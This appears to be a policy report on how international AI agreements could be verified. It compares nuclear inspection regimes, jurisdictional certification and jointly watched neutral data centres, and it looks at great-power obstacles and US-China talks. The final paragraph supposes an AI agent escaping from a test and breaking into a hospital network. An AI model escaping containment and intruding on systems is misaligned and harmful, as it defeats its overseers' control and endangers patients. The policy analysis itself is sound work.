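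Euratom, whose inspectors are officials of the European Commission, has worked with the IAEA under a similar agreement since 1977. When governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that relying on Euratom would mean letting Western Europe inspect itself. Under the eventual compromise, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA verified their findings. Under their 1992 partnership, the two organizations also aim to avoid sending two people to do one person's job.

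The IAEA still has to reach its own conclusion because it answers to countries outside the region. If it just repeated what ABACC or Euratom had found, Japan or Egypt would learn nothing they couldn't have learned from the regional body, and the IAEA would repeat any mistakes that body had made. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, lists independent conclusions among the principles of the IAEA's arrangement with ABACC.

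A partial check by the international body can easily miss a rare problem. If a regional AI body had wrongly cleared two of 100 data centres, an international body that inspected ten at random would have only a 19 percent chance of visiting at least one of them. The agreement with Brazil and Argentina partly addresses this by concentrating inspections on the stages of production where someone could readily make material for a bomb. An AI inspectorate could similarly concentrate on the sites large enough to train the most capable models.

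The European Union's AI Office could become a regional body of this kind, since it can already test general-purpose models. But the United States and China don't belong to any regional body that both would trust to inspect them. Regional inspection therefore seems better suited to groups of smaller countries that want to share inspectors.

The South American agreement also lets either country use nuclear material to power submarines, under special procedures. Governments would probably demand a similar exception for military AI. If that exception were too broad, a state could move a banned training run to a military site and claim that the run was covered.

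### Would an international inspectorate work better?

Mutual inspection becomes unwieldy as more countries join. If ten countries all inspect each other, they need 90 arrangements, because each has to inspect the other nine. With 190 countries, the number rises to 35,910. A single inspectorate needs only one arrangement with each country.

Past treaties broadly fit this logic. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. International organisations supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent of the multilateral cases but only 4.9 percent of the bilateral ones. In nearly all the other bilateral cases, the parties inspected each other.

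These counts show what governments have been willing to sign, but not whether inspectors caught anyone cheating. They also leave out any treaty that failed because the negotiators couldn't agree on inspections. The samples are small. There are only 99 mechanisms in total, so 4.9 percent of the bilateral ones can't be more than four cases, and a treaty with several mechanisms counts several times. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and the university published it as a blog post, so its findings aren't settled.

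Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need a purpose-built inspectorate. By the same reasoning, an agreement between only the United States and China probably wouldn't have one. The choice of inspectors may therefore depend more on how many countries sign than on the technology.

In the same data, international inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the treaty parties did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest a similar approach for an AI inspectorate, which would continuously monitor data such as electricity use and chip exports and send people to a site when something looked wrong. They would also like a multilateral treaty to bar members from obstructing each other's satellites and other intelligence tools, though all ten promises of this kind in their data were in bilateral treaties.

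An AI inspectorate would be difficult to staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Matching those engineers' salaries for 100 inspectors would cost $50 million to $300 million a year, compared with at most about $13 million for the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors. The inspectorate could hire less experienced people, but they might miss more problems.

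The OPCW also limits how long its staff can stay, usually to seven years, and loses expertise when they leave. This could do more harm in AI, where Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect a new cycle of capabilities every six to 24 months. The inspection rules for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work, but an AI inspectorate would have to keep rewriting its methods. If every change needed all members' consent, any one of them could keep an outdated method in use.

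Inspectors would also have to judge whether an AI system's abilities are dangerous, because the same chips can train a medical model or a tool for attacking computer networks. This is harder than checking whether a chemical is present, and rival states may disagree about the danger even when they agree on the evidence.

### Which of the IAEA's tools could it borrow?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. She asked how hard an AI version of each would be to build, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. She discussed three in detail.

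Krawec rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts, each following certain countries, then confirm or discard the entries. Researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or developer. Inspectors might learn from it that a company with no declared data centre was buying cooling equipment, though the database wouldn't reveal a secret training run by itself.

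She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some countries tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about their trade in uranium ore. AI developers could similarly publish more about security incidents, outside audits and the computing they use. But a developer that was breaking the rules could leave the violation out.

The third tool, a complete list of the hardware at each data centre, gets a low rating because it would need an international body with the power to demand one. Nuclear plants already list all their nuclear material, and the IAEA compares the lists with what its inspectors find. The hardware list would help compute accounting the most, because that accounting starts from a count of the chips. Krawec's ratings measure how easy a tool would be to introduce, so a high rating doesn't mean the tool would catch a determined cheat.

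Krawec thinks the AI field should copy the IAEA's practice of comparing information from separate sources, though she doesn't argue for or against an IAEA for AI. If a country's declaration, the inspectors' measurements and public records all have to agree, a country that wants to cheat has to falsify all three.

### Certifying the state instead of the company

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, a form of indirect verification. Each state would license and inspect its own developers and data centres. A new International AI Organization would then judge whether the state's laws and regulators met a common standard, much as the aviation ratings apply to a country's aviation authority rather than its airlines.

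As one version of the standard, they suggest that a state should have to license:

- models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP;
- companies that train models above a set amount of computing;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which couldn't serve unlicensed companies or projects.

Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so a state that didn't apply them would risk losing its own certificate. Under most treaties, by contrast, punishing a violator depends on political will, and many governments would rather leave it to others.

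The arrangement protects secrets because foreign officials never need to inspect a developer. The host state's regulator can examine the weights and training code, while the international organisation sees only the state's laws, the regulator's resources and evidence of enforcement. Trager and colleagues call the national regulators a "firewall" against leaks. A state without enough experts could ask the organisation to inspect its companies directly.

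Some secrets could still leak through the standards. Suppose a developer in A discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The organisation should then lower its FLOP threshold, but A may not want to explain why. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could consider a state's recommendation without hearing the technical reasons. Other members might then suspect A of trying to burden their developers with unnecessary rules.

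The larger problem is that the organisation has to believe what A's regulator tells it. If A's army wants a banned model, the government can order the regulator to ignore it and give the visitors files that show nothing wrong. The visitors may correctly find that A has good laws and competent staff, and still miss the model. A certificate therefore offers the least assurance about a state that has a lot to hide. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it excludes models built under the state's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services.

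The organisation could reduce this problem by watching A's regulator at work, as the FDA did with European drug inspectors, and by requiring evidence from devices that A can't easily alter. But the more direct evidence it demanded, the less A could keep secret. Trager and colleagues expect the United States and China to run their own regulators, so direct inspections would mostly happen in smaller countries, where the risk from secret projects is probably lower.

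The Financial Action Task Force evaluates national rules against money laundering, and its experience suggests that governments will change their laws to stay in good standing. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. They note that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much crime the new laws prevented.

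Few governments could afford to threaten to cut off trade with the United States or China, as they might with a small country. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether someone had used a forbidden model to design a shirt or write the software in a car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a large market left, other states might stop enforcing the bans too.

### A data centre that both rivals watch

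Harack and colleagues propose another way for A to give B direct evidence without letting B's inspectors see A's models. The two rivals would use a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, controlled by that country or an international body. Both rivals would inspect and monitor it, and normally nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both.

B could use it to check whether a model trained in A followed an agreed rule:

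1. While A trains the model, equipment that both sides have examined records hashes of the data and code. B gets the hashes but not the data.
2. A later sends the original data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form. B sends its tests, which it may also want to keep secret.
3. The computers there confirm that A's data match the hashes, and then run B's tests on them.
4. Both sides receive the result, and the computers delete the secret material.

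B would learn only whether the model passed, and A couldn't train the model on B's questions. The tests would run on the records of A's work, so B wouldn't have to guess from power readings. A and B would still need trustworthy equipment inside A's data centre to record the hashes. If A trained a second model somewhere else, the neutral computers would never receive its data.

The method is also hard to apply to models that use the internet, because nobody can recreate everything outside the data centre, and an outside connection could let either side smuggle data in or out. This is a serious limit because many AI agents now search websites and operate other software.

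Some results may need human judgement, but human assessors can't delete what they have seen. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors could report only a yes or no, and then be banned from working for governments or major AI companies for some years. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live at an isolated site for years. Few qualified people would accept that, so it could only be a last resort.

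The host country would need reasonable relations with both rivals, a reliable electricity supply, and enough security to resist foreign intelligence services. Switzerland has long hosted international organisations, and Singapore has close ties with both Washington and Beijing, but a rival might still object to either country. No government is known to have offered to host. Harack and colleagues think the host would gain little diplomatic or military power from the arrangement, but it could become a target for spies and saboteurs.

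The host could also seize the building. Even if the rivals supplied all the guards, as countries can at their embassies, the host's army could overpower them. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each rival could keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that can store data. This would protect the secrets if it worked in time, but it would also let A destroy the evidence when it expected to fail a test. The agreement would need to specify what happens after an unexplained wipe. If every such wipe automatically counted as a violation by A, B could frame A by wiping the computers itself.

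Using several sites in different countries would make it harder for one host to obstruct the whole system. Suppose each host has a 2 percent chance of seizing its site in any year. The chance of losing a single site within ten years is 18 percent. With three sites whose risks are independent, the chance of losing all of them falls to 0.6 percent, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 45 percent. More sites make it easier to keep testing but give A more reason to worry about theft. A could limit the damage by sending data only for the duration of a test and never storing a model at all three sites.

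The rivals could also do some of their ordinary AI work in neutral data centres. A state that left the agreement would lose access to those chips, so it would have more reason to stay. Governments would be hard to persuade, though, because each would have to put valuable computers where it might lose them in a crisis.

Harack and colleagues think construction of such a data centre could plausibly start right away, but protecting it from the most capable attackers raises security problems with no publicly known solution. Several of their proposals depend on the data centre, so they consider its feasibility a crucial open question.

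### Spying, vetoes and great powers

A government may reasonably fear that foreign inspectors will use their access to steal technology, and no promise of confidentiality can remove that fear. But inspectors don't always need to take information away. The agreement with Brazil and Argentina lets the IAEA examine especially sensitive design documents on the premises of the country or ABACC, provided the documents remain available for it to examine again later. The IAEA must also ask for no more information than it needs. An AI inspector could read a developer's training log under the same terms.

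States can also interfere with inspections by rejecting inspectors. Brazil and Argentina can object to any inspector the IAEA proposes, even one they have previously accepted, and the IAEA must then suggest someone else. In 2023 Iran used a similar right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. A state that keeps rejecting individual inspectors can weaken an inspectorate without openly refusing an inspection.

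Abolishing these vetoes isn't realistic, since any government will want to keep out a suspected spy. Under the 1991 agreement, if repeated refusals would impede inspections, the IAEA's director general can take the matter to its governing board. An AI agreement could go further by requiring a large pool of inspectors to be approved in advance and limiting how many each state can reject in a year. If B had 60 approved inspectors and A could reject only six a year, A couldn't easily remove all the experts on one kind of equipment. A government that wanted to obstruct an inspection could still delay the inspectors' visas, so the agreement should set a deadline for issuing them.

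The hardest objection is that great powers may refuse inspection altogether. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA has to verify the declarations of countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, made no such promise and accept only limited inspections under voluntary agreements. In AI, the countries that others most want to check are those with the most advanced programmes. Trager and colleagues add that the great powers share an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI conflict and each might want to use the inspectorate to learn about its rivals.

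The United Nations Security Council couldn't easily force the United States or China to comply with inspections, because both can veto its decisions. Smaller states may not ask for an inspection at all. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have historically not used their right to demand a special inspection when the suspected violator had a powerful protector. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help small states that are afraid to speak up. The host could still refuse to let inspectors in, but other countries could at least act on that refusal.

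Great powers have accepted intrusive inspections when they got the same access in return. American inspectors could watch the missile plant at Votkinsk because Soviet inspectors could watch one in Utah. The United States and China would therefore probably start by inspecting each other, even if they later joined a larger inspectorate. Other countries could press them to share at least their conclusions and ask to send a few observers.

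### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk, but about more modest measures. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments are not known to have agreed to inspect each other's models or data centres.

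A channel for reporting AI incidents could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the US government could use the channel to explain quickly that the agent had escaped from a test. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe this, and might ask for the agent's logs. The two governments could prepare now by agreeing which records each would hand over after an incident and who could question the engineers. They could then rehearse with an invented accident at a commercial data centre, so that neither would have to reveal real secrets.
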